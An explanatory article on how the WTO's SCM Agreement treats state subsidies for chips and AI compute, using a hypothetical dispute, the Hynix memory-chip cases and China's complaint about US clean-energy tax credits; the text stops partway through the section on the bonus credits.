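# WTO subsidy rules and state support for semiconductors and AI compute

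## What WTO law counts as a subsidy and what it forbids

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is an intergovernmental organisation with 166 members that administers the main treaties on international trade. Since 1995, one of these treaties, the Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (the SCM Agreement), has limited the support that governments may give to producers of goods. Governments in North America, Europe and Asia now spend heavily on grants, cheap loans, tax credits and share purchases to attract semiconductor factories and AI data centres. The SCM Agreement is the main international law on such spending.

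The WTO's subsidy agreement bans only two narrow kinds of subsidy outright. It lets other members act against a much larger group if they can prove harm to their trade, and it does not restrict the rest. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, points out that the agreement covers only goods. Support for a service such as rented computing time therefore raises separate questions.

A government that objects to another member's subsidy can challenge it before a panel, usually three trade specialists who serve for that one case. The panel first establishes, in order, whether there was a financial contribution, whether it benefited the recipient, and whether the support was specific to certain firms, industries or regions. It then decides whether the subsidy is of a banned kind or, if not, whether it has harmed the complaining country. The Trade Compliance Center's *WTO*, a US government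 site, has the text members originally agreed, while a University of Oslo edition, *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (SCM Agreement)* (1994), omits the provisions that have since expired.

For example, the parliament of Norland, an imaginary country, passes a law to support chip production, and the industry ministry gives a chipmaker $2 billion toward a $10 billion memory-chip factory. Westmark, another imaginary country, has its own memory-chip maker and objects.

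### Financial contribution and benefit

Under Article 1, a subsidy begins with a financial contribution by a government or a public body, meaning an entity whose acts count as the government's own. The contribution can take four forms:

- a transfer of money, or a commitment that may lead to one (grants, loans, purchases of shares, loan guarantees);
- revenue that the government would otherwise collect and gives up, as with a tax credit;
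- goods or services other than general infrastructure, or government purchases of goods;
- payments into a funding mechanism, or the use of a private body that the government "entrusts or directs" to give such support in its place.

Income or price support also qualifies. Norland's grant falls under the first form, and so would a guarantee, even if the ministry never had to pay out on it. Cheap land or electricity for the factory would fall under the third. A public motorway passing the factory would not, because it is general infrastructure. A tariff on foreign chips would also help the chipmaker, perhaps more than the grant, but other WTO rules govern tariffs because the government gives the firm nothing on the list.

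Westmark can easily show that the money came from the government because a ministry paid it. If a state-owned bank or investment fund had paid it instead, Westmark would first have to prove that the bank or fund was a public body, which is a disputed issue in the EU's duties on Chinese electric cars.

The contribution must also confer a benefit, which means terms better than the recipient could have had on the market. The whole of the $2 billion grant is a benefit, because no investor would give that money away. The benefit of a loan is the difference between the interest the recipient pays and what it would pay on the market. If the ministry had lent the $2 billion at 3 percent when banks were charging 7, the benefit would be four percentage points, or $80 million in the first year. The market rate is much harder to determine for a company that private lenders are avoiding, as the disputes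 over the Korean chipmaker Hynix showed.

### Specificity

The agreement's bans and remedies apply only to a subsidy that is specific. Under Article 2, this is easy to prove when the law itself restricts who can apply. Norland's law limits its grants to chip producers, so the grants are specific and Westmark needs no further evidence on this point.

If Norland had instead offered a 20 percent tax credit to every company that invests more than $10 million, with the conditions written into the statute and no official free to refuse, the credit would not be specific on its face. To qualify for this treatment, a subsidy's criteria must be neutral and economic and must apply across industries (the agreement's examples are the number of employees and the size of the enterprise), eligibility must be automatic, and the authorities must follow the rules strictly. A corporate tax rate that applies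 to everyone is not specific either, however low it is.

A panel can still find that a programme drafted as general is specific in fact. It may consider whether only a few firms use the programme, whether certain firms are its main users or receive disproportionately large amounts, and how officials have used any discretion they have. If chipmakers account for 5 percent of Norland's manufacturing and collect 70 percent of the credit, Westmark has a good argument that the credit is specific. The argument would be weaker if Norland made little besides chips, or if the programme were a year old and other industries had not yet applied, because the panel must take account of how diversified the economy is and how long the programme has run. Support limited to certain enterprises in a designated region is also specific. Any finding of specificity requires what the agreement calls "positive evidence",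 and suspicion about a government's motives is not enough.

### The two banned kinds

Article 3 prohibits subsidies that depend on exporting and subsidies that depend on using domestic instead of imported goods. The second kind is known as a local content subsidy. Members may not grant or maintain either kind, and a complainant does not have to prove harm. It also does not have to prove specificity, because prohibited subsidies automatically count as specific.

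If Norland's contract requires the chipmaker to sell half its output abroad, the grant is an export subsidy, even if that is only one of many conditions. A grant can also be tied to exports in fact without the link appearing in any document, for instance when the ministry sets each grant by the export earnings it expects from the factory. Under a footnote, however, a subsidy is not an export subsidy merely because the recipient exports. Without that footnote, almost any grant to a chipmaker could be challenged, since a large chip factory rarely relies on domestic sales alone.

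The grant is a local content subsidy if the contract requires the chipmaker to buy Norland's silicon wafers or Norland's etching machines. Requiring the factory to be in Norland does not make it one, because that condition does not restrict whose goods the chipmaker buys. A government can therefore pay an industry to produce at home without violating the prohibition, as long as the factory is free to choose its suppliers. This is probably the most useful thing to know about Article 3 when reading a modern chip law, because the aim of such laws (more production at home) is lawful in itself and Article 3 prohibits only certain conditions.

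### Proving harm

Suppose Norland attached neither condition. Its grant is then an actionable subsidy, which it may pay unless another member proves adverse effects. Article 5 lists three kinds: injury to another member's domestic industry, the loss of benefits a member secured under WTO rules (a tariff cut Norland promised is worth less if subsidised local chips take the market anyway), and serious prejudice. Disputes before panels mainly concern serious prejudice.

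Under Article 6, Westmark could show that the grant displaced or held back its chip sales in Norland or a third country. It could also show that the subsidised chips had a significant effect in a shared market by undercutting Westmark's prices, pushing prices down, keeping them from rising, or taking particular sales from Westmark's firm. A growing share of the world market is a further ground, but only for primary products and commodities.

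Market shares are compared with what they would have been without the subsidy. If the subsidised Norland firm's share of a third market falls from 30 to 28 percent, but would otherwise have fallen to 20, this still counts under the agreement as a shift against the unsubsidised product. Trends must normally cover at least a year.

Most of the difficulty lies in this counterfactual. Memory-chip prices move with demand for phones and servers, and Westmark's chipmaker may have lost orders because its technology was a generation behind or because a customer wanted a second supplier. Norland will argue that the company would have built the factory without help, and if the panel agrees, most of the harm can't be attributed to the subsidy. A chip factory also takes years to build. Until it is running and shipping chips, Westmark can't point to any sales lost to it and can allege only a threat of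 serious prejudice. A footnote to Article 5 accepts a threat as sufficient, but the evidence for one is weaker.

Displacement does not count as serious prejudice where the complaining country itself prohibits or restricts exports of the product, unless the restriction is isolated or insignificant. This exclusion could matter a good deal for chips, because a government that limits its chip exports on security grounds may weaken its own claims about lost customers, though not its claims about prices.

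The agreement once made serious prejudice easier to prove. Under Article 6.1, a panel presumed it if subsidies exceeded 5 percent of a product's value, covered an industry's operating losses, or wrote off debts to the government. Norland's grant, spread over ten years, comes to $200 million a year, which is 8 percent of sales if the factory sells $2.5 billion of chips a year. Under the old rule, Norland would have had to prove that its grant caused none of the listed harms. Article 6.1 has expired, so Westmark now bears the burden of proof from the start.

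Evidence about subsidies is scarce because fewer than half of WTO members report them on time. The WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026) reports that 73 members had filed the notifications due in June 2025 and 93 had not. The submission rate was 44 percent, compared with 77 percent for 1995.

### The two remedies

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trade Guide* lists two possible remedies for harmed companies, a WTO dispute or a countervailing duty. Only governments can bring a WTO dispute, so Westmark's chipmaker has to persuade its own ministry to bring one. The procedure and the outcome depend on the kind of subsidy.

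| | Prohibited subsidy | Actionable subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| What the complainant must prove | A subsidy with an export or local content condition | A specific subsidy and its adverse effects |
| Talks before it can request a panel | 30 days | 60 days |
| Time for the panel's report | 90 days | 120 days |
| Time for an appeal | 30 days, at most 60 | 60 days, at most 90 |
| What the losing government must do | Withdraw the subsidy without delay | Remove the adverse effects or withdraw the subsidy, within six months |
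| Retaliation if it does not | "Appropriate" countermeasures | Countermeasures in proportion to the adverse effects |

Governments do not keep to this timetable. China began its complaint about US clean-energy tax credits in March 2024, the WTO set up a panel that September, and the panel reported in January 2026, according to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), an analysis for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries.

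Retaliation means that the winning country suspends trade concessions, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The Dispute Settlement Body, in which all WTO members sit, must authorise it unless every member, including the winner, agrees to refuse, so approval is almost automatic. For an actionable subsidy, the amount of retaliation is based on the harm. If arbitrators value the damage to Westmark at $150 million a year, Westmark can retaliate to about that extent, and it may target goods unrelated to chips. Norland may well decide that a chip industry is worth the lost trade. As Naidu points out, most developing countries are in an even weaker position because their markets are too small for their tariffs to hurt a large economy, so they may win a case against the United States or the EU and be unable to enforce the ruling.

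A countervailing duty is an extra import duty that offsets a foreign subsidy. A country can impose one without a WTO ruling, after an investigation by its own authorities. The domestic industry normally has to apply, with evidence of a subsidy, of injury, and of a causal link between the two. The producers that support the application must together produce more than those that oppose it, and at least a quarter of national output. If firms with 30 percent of Westmark's production support it, firms with 20 percent oppose it and the rest stay silent, the authorities can proceed. They normally have a year to finish, and at most 18 months, and must drop the case if the subsidy is below 1 percent of the product's value. If they find that Norland's grant is worth 8 percent of the value of the factory's chips, they can add a duty of up to 8 percent to those chips.

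Such a duty protects Westmark's chipmaker only in its home market, not against lost sales in Norland or in third countries. Even at home, a duty on memory chips does not by itself apply to chips imported inside finished phones. To address the lost sales abroad, Westmark needs the WTO complaint. It may pursue the duty and the complaint at the same time, but it cannot use both a duty and retaliation against the same effects in its own market.

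Neither remedy is designed to recover money already paid. The duty goes to Westmark's treasury, and the Norland chipmaker keeps its $2 billion. A WTO ruling obliges Norland to withdraw the subsidy or deal with its effects, but the agreement has no procedure for compensating Westmark's firm for sales it has already lost. These remedies work fairly well against a tax credit that a government renews every year and can repeal, but badly against a factory grant, because the ministry paid the money long ago and the factory will stand for decades.

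### Aid that was safe until 2000

The original agreement had a third category. Under Article 8, members could not challenge certain specific subsidies or impose duties against them if the subsidising government notified the programme in advance and met detailed conditions.

A government could cover up to 75 percent of the cost of industrial research and up to 50 percent of the cost of what the agreement called pre-competitive development, which ended at a first prototype unfit for commercial use. The money could pay for researchers, equipment used only in research and similar costs. Regional aid had to go to areas where income or output per head was no more than 85 percent of the national average, or where unemployment was at least 110 percent of it. The aid also had to be open to firms across the region. Environmental aid could cover up to 20 percent of the one-time cost of adapting existing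 plants to new legal requirements.

Norland's factory would have met none of these conditions. A production line is well past the prototype stage, and a grant to a single firm is not general regional aid, however poor its district. A research laboratory might have qualified. If it had cost $300 million and the ministry had paid $200 million, the ministry's 67 percent share would have been within the limit for industrial research but over the limit for development. It would also have been over the limit for a programme that spanned both, which was the average of the two, or 62.5 percent.

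Even if aid met every condition, Article 9 allowed a member that suffered damage "difficult to repair" to take the matter to the WTO's subsidies committee, which could recommend changes and eventually authorise countermeasures.

Article 8, the agreement's safe harbour, lapsed on 1 January 2000. Article 9 and the 5 percent presumption in Article 6.1, which had made it easier for complainants to prove their case, expired under the same provision. The lapse did not make research, regional and environmental aid illegal, but where such aid is specific, it can be challenged on the same terms as a factory grant.

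The African Group, which negotiates for African members at the WTO, wants to restore Article 8 with higher ceilings, arguing that its expiry hampers industrialisation and adaptation to environmental standards. Naidu supports the proposal and would also protect some local content measures in developing countries. But reinstating the old text for everyone would most benefit the governments with the largest research budgets, most of which are not African.

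### What the agreement does not limit

The agreement sets no ceiling on how much a government may spend. Writing about recent clean-energy subsidies, Naidu points out that it prohibits local content subsidies but does not address the overall scale of support or its effect on members that cannot match it. If Norland raised its grant from $2 billion to $20 billion, Westmark might find harm easier to prove, but the amount itself would break no rule. If twenty governments did the same, each grant would still need its own complaint, complainant and evidence of harm.

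The WTO has no prosecutor, so subsidy cases depend on complaints from member governments. A government that subsidises its own chipmakers has a reason not to complain about others, since it can expect a complaint in return.

The agreement also covers only harm to trade. Norland's taxpayers have no claim if the factory closes after five years, and neither do nearby households if their electricity becomes more expensive. A foreign government has no claim based on fear of what the chips will make possible, and it will struggle to show any adverse effect if its country neither makes nor sells a competing product. Countries that only buy chips may even gain from the subsidy through lower prices. These limits follow from the treaty's purpose, which is to protect each member's trade from the others. Members that break its rules may try to invoke the security exception, a clause in the General Agreement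 on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) on essential security interests, though whether it excuses a subsidy is contested.

### How disputes stall

A panel report with either kind of ruling in the table binds the parties only when the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it, which happens almost automatically within 30 days unless one side appeals. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal with seven seats, and three of its members must hear each case.

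The WTO's Appellate Body now has no members. The first Trump administration blocked replacements for retiring members, and the Biden administration did not reverse the policy, as Howse recounts in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*. In December 2019 the body fell below three members and could take no new cases. The last member's term expired in 2020, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

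This lets a losing government block a ruling by appealing it. The Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a tribunal without members stays pending. If Norland loses before the panel, it can appeal and keep its subsidy. It has no binding duty to change anything, and Westmark cannot obtain permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. Naidu counted more than thirty such appeals by July 2026. Over half came from developing countries, a group that in this count includes China and Korea, so the practice has spread well beyond the United States, which made it possible. The United States used it in February 2026 against the ruling on its clean-energy tax credits.

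The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), a summary of the Dispute Settlement Body's meeting of 24 November 2026, reports that Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, put forward for the 102nd time a proposal to fill the seats on the Appellate Body. The United States refused again. It accused the Appellate Body of creating rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and referred back to a list of 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

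The American complaint about the WTO's Appellate Body concerns subsidy and trade-remedy cases in particular, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*. Some other members share some of the concerns. Defenders of the tribunal reply that it had few resources and had to apply vague treaty language. Both sides have a point about the SCM Agreement, which leaves terms as important as "public body" undefined, so any tribunal that applies them has to define them.

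In 2020, some members set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants agree in advance to send appeals to arbitrators, using a general arbitration clause in the WTO's dispute rules. The EU (2026) told the Dispute Settlement Body in April 2026 that the arrangement covers 61 members and 60 percent of world trade. Arbitration is mandatory only between participants, as Pahis explains in *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (2024). If either side is outside the arrangement, the loser can still block a binding ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. The EU, China and Japan take part, but the United States does not. A Chinese complaint about European chip subsidies could therefore end in a binding decision, while one about American subsidies could do so only if the United States chose not to block it.

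Losers do sometimes accept a report. Neither side appealed a 2021 panel report on American duties on Spanish olives, and the dispute continued through to retaliation, which the WTO announced in *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*. Other governments use an unadopted report as a basis for bargaining. China and Türkiye have had a panel report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles since July 2026 and, according to the WTO, have asked for more time before the Dispute Settlement Body considers it so that they can seek a settlement. Members have also discussed making panel reports final, which would solve the problem by removing the right to appeal. They still file complaints, with 13 in 2025 compared with 10 the year before, according to figures summarised by MLex.

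Countries can still impose countervailing duties while the Appellate Body cannot hear appeals, because a national authority doesn't need WTO approval to impose one. If Norland challenges Westmark's duty at the WTO and wins, Westmark too can block the ruling by appealing it, and keep the duty.

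## The Hynix memory-chip cases, 2003 to 2009

The United States, the EU and Japan each imposed countervailing duties on memory chips from the Korean company Hynix after its creditors saved it from bankruptcy. Korea challenged all three duties at the WTO (DS296 against the United States, DS299 against the EU and DS336 against Japan). The Appellate Body, which still had members then, heard appeals in the American and Japanese cases. Much of the help came from banks that were not public bodies, so the importing countries had to prove that the Korean government had entrusted or directed those banks to provide it. They also had to determine how much the help was worth to a company that ordinary lenders were avoiding.

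### The rescue and the three duties

Hynix made dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. According to Prusa (2008), in *US*, worldwide DRAM sales fell from over $40 billion in 1995 to under $10 billion in 2001, although the capacity of a standard chip grew 64-fold over the same period. Every manufacturer was losing money. Hynix, a former division of the Hyundai group, owed billions and accounted for almost 4 percent of Korea's exports in 2000.

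The WTO Appellate Body's report on the American duty, *United States* (2005), describes how creditors kept Hynix going. At the end of 2000, a group of banks lent it 800 billion won to cover debts about to fall due. The Korea Development Bank, a public body, then ran a programme for companies that could not repay their maturing bonds. For every 100 billion won of these bonds, the company repaid 20 billion and issued new bonds for the other 80 billion. The development bank kept 8 billion of the new bonds, the company's creditors bought 16 billion, and investors bought the remaining 56 billion in bundles with a partial guarantee from a credit fund. In May 2001, 17 major creditors agreed to postpone and refinance more of Hynix's debt. In October 2001, the creditors exchanged almost 3 trillion won of debt for shares, forgave another 1.45 trillion and made new loans. Hynix still needed a second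 large restructuring in December 2002.

Micron, an American competitor, offered $3.4 billion for Hynix's memory business in early 2002. Hynix's board rejected the offer in May, and Micron then asked the US government for a countervailing duty, as it had threatened to do. The Commerce Department calculated a subsidy of 44.29 percent, and the duty took effect at that rate in August 2003. Samsung, the other Korean producer the department investigated, had a subsidy rate of only 0.04 percent and paid no duty. The EU imposed a duty of 34.8 percent on Hynix in the same month. Japan imposed one of 27.2 percent in January 2006, after the Japanese chipmaker Elpida and Micron's Japanese subsidiary applied for it.

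### When a private bank acts for the government

The Commerce Department divided the creditors it did not treat as public bodies into two groups, banks that the government owned or controlled and banks in which the government had a small stake or none. Some banks in the first group belonged entirely to the state, and the panel remarked that the department might have been entitled to call them public bodies. Because it had not, it had to meet the "entrusts or directs" test in Article 1 for these banks as well as the others.

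The panel took "entrusts" and "directs" to mean delegation and command. The Appellate Body found this too narrow. It held that a government entrusts a bank when it gives the bank responsibility for a task, and directs the bank when it exercises authority over it, formally or informally. Both usually involve some threat or inducement. For example, a minister who hints that a bank's licence depends on a loan to the chipmaker is directing the bank, even if nothing is in writing. General policy statements, such as a speech about the national importance of chips, are not enough, and neither is mere encouragement or regulation that happens to help a company.

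Officials had threatened Korea First Bank, but it refused to take part in the bond programme. Korea argued that a bank that refuses cannot have been directed to take part. The Appellate Body disagreed, because a bank can defy an order and accept the consequences. It added, however, that a bank that provides no money makes no financial contribution. Without a financial contribution, there is no subsidy for a countervailing duty to offset.

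The larger disagreement was about evidence. The Commerce Department had no written order to the banks. It relied on many smaller facts, including these:

- The financial regulator raised the limit on lending to a single borrower, so that banks could lend Hynix more.
- According to the department, a senior official from the regulator attended a creditors' meeting and urged the banks to carry out what they had resolved.
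- An internal paper at Kookmin Bank gave nine reasons for joining the 800 billion won loan, one of which was government policy.
- Kookmin told American investors in a prospectus that government policy might lead it to make loans it would otherwise refuse.
- Officials threatened to fine Hana Bank if it did not support another company in the Hyundai group.

The department inferred from these and other facts that the government wanted to save Hynix, could influence the banks, and had pressured them. The panel accepted that the government had a policy of saving Hynix and some capacity to influence the banks, but not that it had used this influence on all the banks in all four transactions through October 2001. The panel went through the evidence item by item, repeatedly asking whether an item proved entrustment or direction, and none of the items listed here did so alone.

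The Appellate Body held that this was the wrong test, because the department had never claimed that any single item was sufficient. It said the panel should have asked whether each item supported the inference the department drew from it, and then whether all the evidence together supported the conclusion.

Suppose an investigator starts with a 50 percent estimate that a government pressured a bank, then finds three independent facts, each three times as likely if the pressure occurred as if it did not. One such fact raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. All three raise them to 27 to 1, or about 96 percent. A panel that required each fact alone to establish a 90 percent probability would reject all three. The calculation depends on the facts being independent, so five newspapers repeating one rumour would count only once.

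Prusa doubts that outsiders can judge the evidence about lending limits without knowing whether the older loans went to Hynix or to the Hyundai group. If they went to the group, Hynix may never have exceeded the limit.

The Appellate Body also found that the panel had wrongly excluded evidence from the department's files and had, in effect, conducted its own investigation. A panel decides whether the national authority gave a reasoned and adequate explanation, not whether the panel would have reached the same conclusion. This gives national authorities a good deal of discretion, and they usually act at the request of a competitor of the company under investigation. The panel's stricter approach would have let governments avoid the subsidy rules by instructing banks orally.

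The Appellate Body reversed the panel's ruling on the subsidy but did not decide whether the American evidence was sufficient, because the panel had left too many factual questions open and the Appellate Body had no power to send the case back. Two years after Korea's first complaint, the 44.29 percent duty remained in force, and no WTO tribunal had found the evidence for it sufficient. Prusa considers the lack of this power a basic flaw in the system, as do Crowley and Palmeter (2009) in *Japan*, who found the same problem in the Japanese case.

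In that case, the panel accepted that the Korean government had directed four banks in October 2001, but not in December 2002. By then, the banks had a restructuring plan from Deutsche Bank, which the panel considered a proper commercial basis for their decision. In *Japan* (2007), its report on the dispute, the Appellate Body rejected this reasoning because the panel should have weighed the rest of the evidence too. A government can order a bank to make a sound loan. For example, if a bank lends at the market rate of 7 percent on government orders, the loan is a financial contribution but confers no benefit, so it is not a subsidy.

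Korea still won on the December 2002 restructuring, because the Appellate Body upheld the panel's separate ruling that Japan had not properly established a benefit. The panel found that Japan had no good grounds for dismissing the Deutsche Bank plan. Japan had cited nine press reports to show government interference in the plan, but the panel found that only one of them suggested any interference.

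### What a failing company's shares are worth

Article 14 of the SCM Agreement sets the standard for measuring a benefit. A government's purchase of shares confers a benefit only if it departs from the usual practice of private investors in that country. This test also matters for the US government's stake in Intel. A government loan is compared with a commercial loan that the company could actually obtain.

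Hynix could not obtain one, so Japan had to construct an interest rate. It started with the rate for creditworthy companies and raised it until a lender would expect the same repayment from a risky company:

(1 + *b*)ⁿ × (1 − *p*) = (1 + *c*)ⁿ × (1 − *q*)

Here *b* is the interest rate for the risky company, *c* the rate for a sound one, *n* the length of the loan in years, *p* the probability that the risky company defaults in that time, and *q* the probability that the sound one does. If sound companies pay 6 percent on a five-year loan, and 2 percent of them default compared with 40 percent of risky companies, *b* is 16.9 percent. A risky company that pays only 7 percent on a loan of $100 million then receives a benefit of about $9.9 million in the first year. The formula assumes that a lender recovers nothing after a default, so it gives a larger benefit than it would if the lender could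 sell the borrower's factory.

Korea objected that Japan had judged the rescue as an outside investor would. It argued that a bank that has already lent to a company may sensibly lend more to protect its old loans, even when an outside investor would not. The Appellate Body replied that there is a single market standard, which rational investors follow whether they are existing lenders or outsiders.

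Crowley and Palmeter defend this with an example. A company will be worth $100 if a rescue succeeds and nothing if it fails, and a rescue costs $10 and has an even chance. The owner should pay, because the expected value is $50 and the cost only $10. Money already lost on the company is irrelevant. An outsider should be willing to pay the $10 as well, in return for a fifth of the company, since a fifth of $50 is $10. (Crowley and Palmeter make it a quarter, but they deduct the cost of the rescue from the company's value and also charge it to the outsider.)

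The example works only if both investors know the same facts. Crowley and Palmeter point out that an insider may know that a chipmaker's unreleased technology is better than its competitors', and that the company may have good reason to keep this secret. They criticise the Appellate Body for suggesting that such gaps in information do not affect the analysis, although they doubt that Korea could have proved that such a gap existed for Hynix.

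Japan had more trouble with the exchange of debt for shares. Its investigators concluded that no private investor would have put money into Hynix. They valued the new shares at zero and counted the full face value of the debt the banks gave up, in effect treating the exchange as a cash grant.

Suppose a bank holds a failing company's bonds, which have a face value of $100 million but would sell for only $30 million. If the bank exchanges them for shares worth $20 million, the benefit is the $10 million difference. If the shares are worthless, the benefit is $30 million. Japan's method would put the benefit at $100 million.

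Crowley and Palmeter would have accepted a value of zero for the shares if Japan had also marked down the debt, because a company whose shares are worthless is unlikely to repay its bonds in full. The Appellate Body ruled on narrower grounds, agreeing with the panel that Japan had overstated the benefit because it had looked at the exchange from the banks' side and had not adequately explained why the shares were worth nothing from Hynix's side. It did not say what the correct figure was. Micron's offer of $3.4 billion shows that the memory business had substantial value in 2002, but creditors are paid before shareholders, so the shares could still have been worth very little.

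The EU had made a similar mistake by treating the loans and the share exchange as grants. The panel in DS299 ruled against this method in 2005, and neither side appealed. The panel observed that a loan is worth less to a company than a grant of the same size, because the company still owes the money.

Korea also argued, more radically, that swapping or postponing old debt transfers no funds and so cannot be a subsidy. The Appellate Body rejected this because a borrower with less to repay is better off. Crowley and Palmeter agree, and add that the opposite ruling would have encouraged governments to disguise subsidies as complex financial transactions.

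In the American case, Korea's seemingly strongest evidence was that foreign banks had charged Hynix about the same interest as other customers. Prusa explains that this proves little, since government intervention could itself make the terms look commercial. Without the government, banks might have expected a 6 percent return from Hynix when they could get 10 percent elsewhere, and would have refused to lend. Once they believed the government would not let Hynix fail, the expected return would have risen to 10 percent and they would have lent on ordinary terms.

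### From a one-off benefit to a duty rate

The rescue of Hynix, like Norland's grant, was a one-off benefit that had to be spread over several years and compared with sales. Japan's formula added interest, because money received early is worth more than the same amount later. Each year's share was an equal part of the benefit plus interest on the part not yet allocated, with the total discounted by one year:

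share in year *k* = [*B*/*n* + *d* × (*B* − (*k* − 1) × *B*/*n*)] ÷ (1 + *d*)

*B* is the benefit, *n* is the number of years and *d* is the interest rate. The table applies the formula to an invented benefit of $500 million, received in 2001 and spread over five years. It assumes 10 percent interest and sales of $1 billion a year. The duty rate is each year's share of the benefit divided by sales.

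| Year | Not yet allocated at the start | Share for the year | Duty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $500 million | $136 million | 13.6% |
| 2002 | $400 million | $127 million | 12.7% |
| 2003 | $300 million | $118 million | 11.8% |
| 2004 | $200 million | $109 million | 10.9% |
| 2005 | $100 million | $100 million | 10.0% |
| 2006 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Japan's investigation covered subsidies in 2003, so its duty corresponded to the third row. But Japan opened the investigation only in August 2004 and imposed the duty in January 2006. It had spread the October 2001 benefit over 2001 to 2005, using the five-year life that Korean law assigned to Hynix's facilities, so by its own calculation no benefit was left to offset when the duty began.

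Article 19.4 forbids a duty higher than the subsidy the authorities found. Japan argued that a finding about 2003 was enough and that it had never determined what Hynix would receive in 2006. The Appellate Body agreed that an authority need not repeat its investigation before it imposes a duty, because requiring this would make investigations endless. But it held that by choosing a five-year period for the benefit, Japan had found that the benefit ended in 2005.

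A longer period would have avoided the problem but lowered the duty rate. Spreading the same $500 million over ten years gives a duty of 8.2 percent for 2003 instead of 11.8 percent, and the benefit lasts until 2010. Crowley and Palmeter note that the right period depends on how long the subsidised equipment remains productive, so an authority cannot simply choose the one that suits it. Memory-chip equipment ages quickly, and if a country waits several years to act against a one-off chip subsidy, the calculated benefit may already have expired.

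### Harm from the subsidy or harm from the imports

Under the agreement, a duty also requires that subsidised imports injure the domestic industry "through the effects of subsidies". The economists are most critical on this point. Korea argued that Japan therefore had to show what the subsidy itself had done, because Hynix might have sold as many chips at the same prices without it. The Appellate Body held that it was enough to show injury from the subsidised imports, and that the agreement did not require an investigation of how Hynix had used the money or what it would otherwise have exported.

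Crowley and Palmeter think the Appellate Body's reading empties the phrase of meaning and invites protectionism. If imported chips with a 5 percent subsidy undercut domestic ones by 50 percent, they would still have undercut them by about 45 percent without it, and the domestic industry would probably have suffered anyway. Under Crowley and Palmeter's approach, the complaining industry would first prove subsidy and injury, and the exporter could then try to show that something else caused the harm. Their reading fits the words of the treaty better. The Appellate Body's reading does limited damage, however, because the duty in this example still cannot exceed 5 percent.

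Prusa reports that the panel in the American case found two errors in the work of the US International Trade Commission, which decides on injury. The commission had not separated the effect of Hynix's chips from that of Samsung's, which made up most Korean DRAM shipments to the United States, and it had not properly accounted for weak demand. The United States did not appeal this part of the ruling. The commission reached the same conclusion on reconsideration without substantively changing its analysis.

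### What became of the duties and of Hynix

Korea could have challenged the commission's second decision but did not, and Prusa suggests two reasons. First, it emerged in December 2003 that the major DRAM manufacturers had been meeting for three years to fix prices, which made Hynix awkward to defend. Second, Hynix had found a way around the American duty by sending chips to China for processing or making them at its new plant there. The duty had helped to move production out of Korea, though not to the United States, and by 2005 it was "effectively moot".

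The EU and the United States ended their duties in 2008. Japan cut its rate to 9.1 percent that year to comply with the ruling and abolished the duty in 2009.

Hynix survived the duties and the next slump. The Korean carrier SK Telecom took control of it in 2012, and it became SK Hynix. In 2025, it was the largest supplier of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that feeds data to AI processors, and Nvidia was its most important customer for that memory.

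## The US clean-energy tax credits and China's complaint

China's complaint about the US Inflation Reduction Act (DS623) concerned extra tax credits for clean-energy projects that used American steel and components. The United States did not contest that these credits were local content subsidies, which Article 3 of the SCM Agreement prohibits, but argued that they protected American public morals. The existence and size of the subsidy, which governments had disputed in the Hynix cases, were not at issue.

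### Earlier cases over renewable energy

Two other WTO rules apply to local content conditions. Article III:4 of the GATT requires a member to treat imported goods no less favourably than its own once they are in the country, a principle called national treatment. The Agreement on Trade-Related Investment Measures (the TRIMs Agreement) applies the principle to conditions that governments place on investors. Under either rule, a complainant can win without proving a subsidy.

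This helped Japan and the EU against Canada. From 2009, the province of Ontario paid above-market rates for renewable electricity, but only to producers that obtained a minimum share of their goods, services or labour in the province. The WTO ruled against this condition under both the GATT and the TRIMs Agreement, as the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *World Trade Organization strikes down climate industrial strategy again* recounts. On the subsidy claim, the Appellate Body held in 2013 that Ontario's rates should be compared with those in a market for wind and solar power, not with those in the whole electricity market, where cheaper plants set the price. It lacked the facts to say whether Ontario had paid more than such a market would, so it could not decide whether the producers had received a benefit.

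India required some solar developers that sold power to the government to use Indian cells and modules. The United States challenged this under the GATT and the TRIMs Agreement and won in 2016. The WTO Appellate Body rejected three defences. India could not rely on the exemption for government purchases, because its government was buying electricity rather than solar cells. The exception for products in short supply did not apply either, because India made few cells but could import more. India also argued that the requirement secured compliance with laws on sustainable development, but the policy documents it cited did not qualify as such laws.

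India then challenged programmes that rewarded the use of local equipment in eight American states, including Washington and California. In 2019, a panel found that the programmes violated national treatment and saw no need to rule on India's subsidy claims. The United States appealed that August, and the Appellate Body stopped functioning before it could decide. The two governments settled both disputes in 2023.

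The complainants won all three cases, but without a ruling that any of the programmes was a prohibited subsidy. Such a ruling would have required faster compliance, because a government must withdraw a prohibited subsidy without delay, while the loser of a GATT case normally gets a "reasonable period" to comply, which can exceed a year.

### How the bonus worked

The Inflation Reduction Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, supports clean electricity through two main kinds of tax credit. An investment credit covers part of the cost of building a project, and a production credit pays for each kilowatt-hour a plant generates in its first ten years. Neither credit requires American goods, and Galbraith and Wu see no breach of WTO rules in either on its face (*The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, 2026). The dispute concerned a bonus added to these credits.

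To earn the bonus, a project had to get all its structural steel and iron from the United States, along with a minimum share, by cost, of its manufactured products, such as solar panels, turbine blades and battery cells. This share was 40 percent for projects begun before 2025 and rises to 55 percent from 2027 for most projects.

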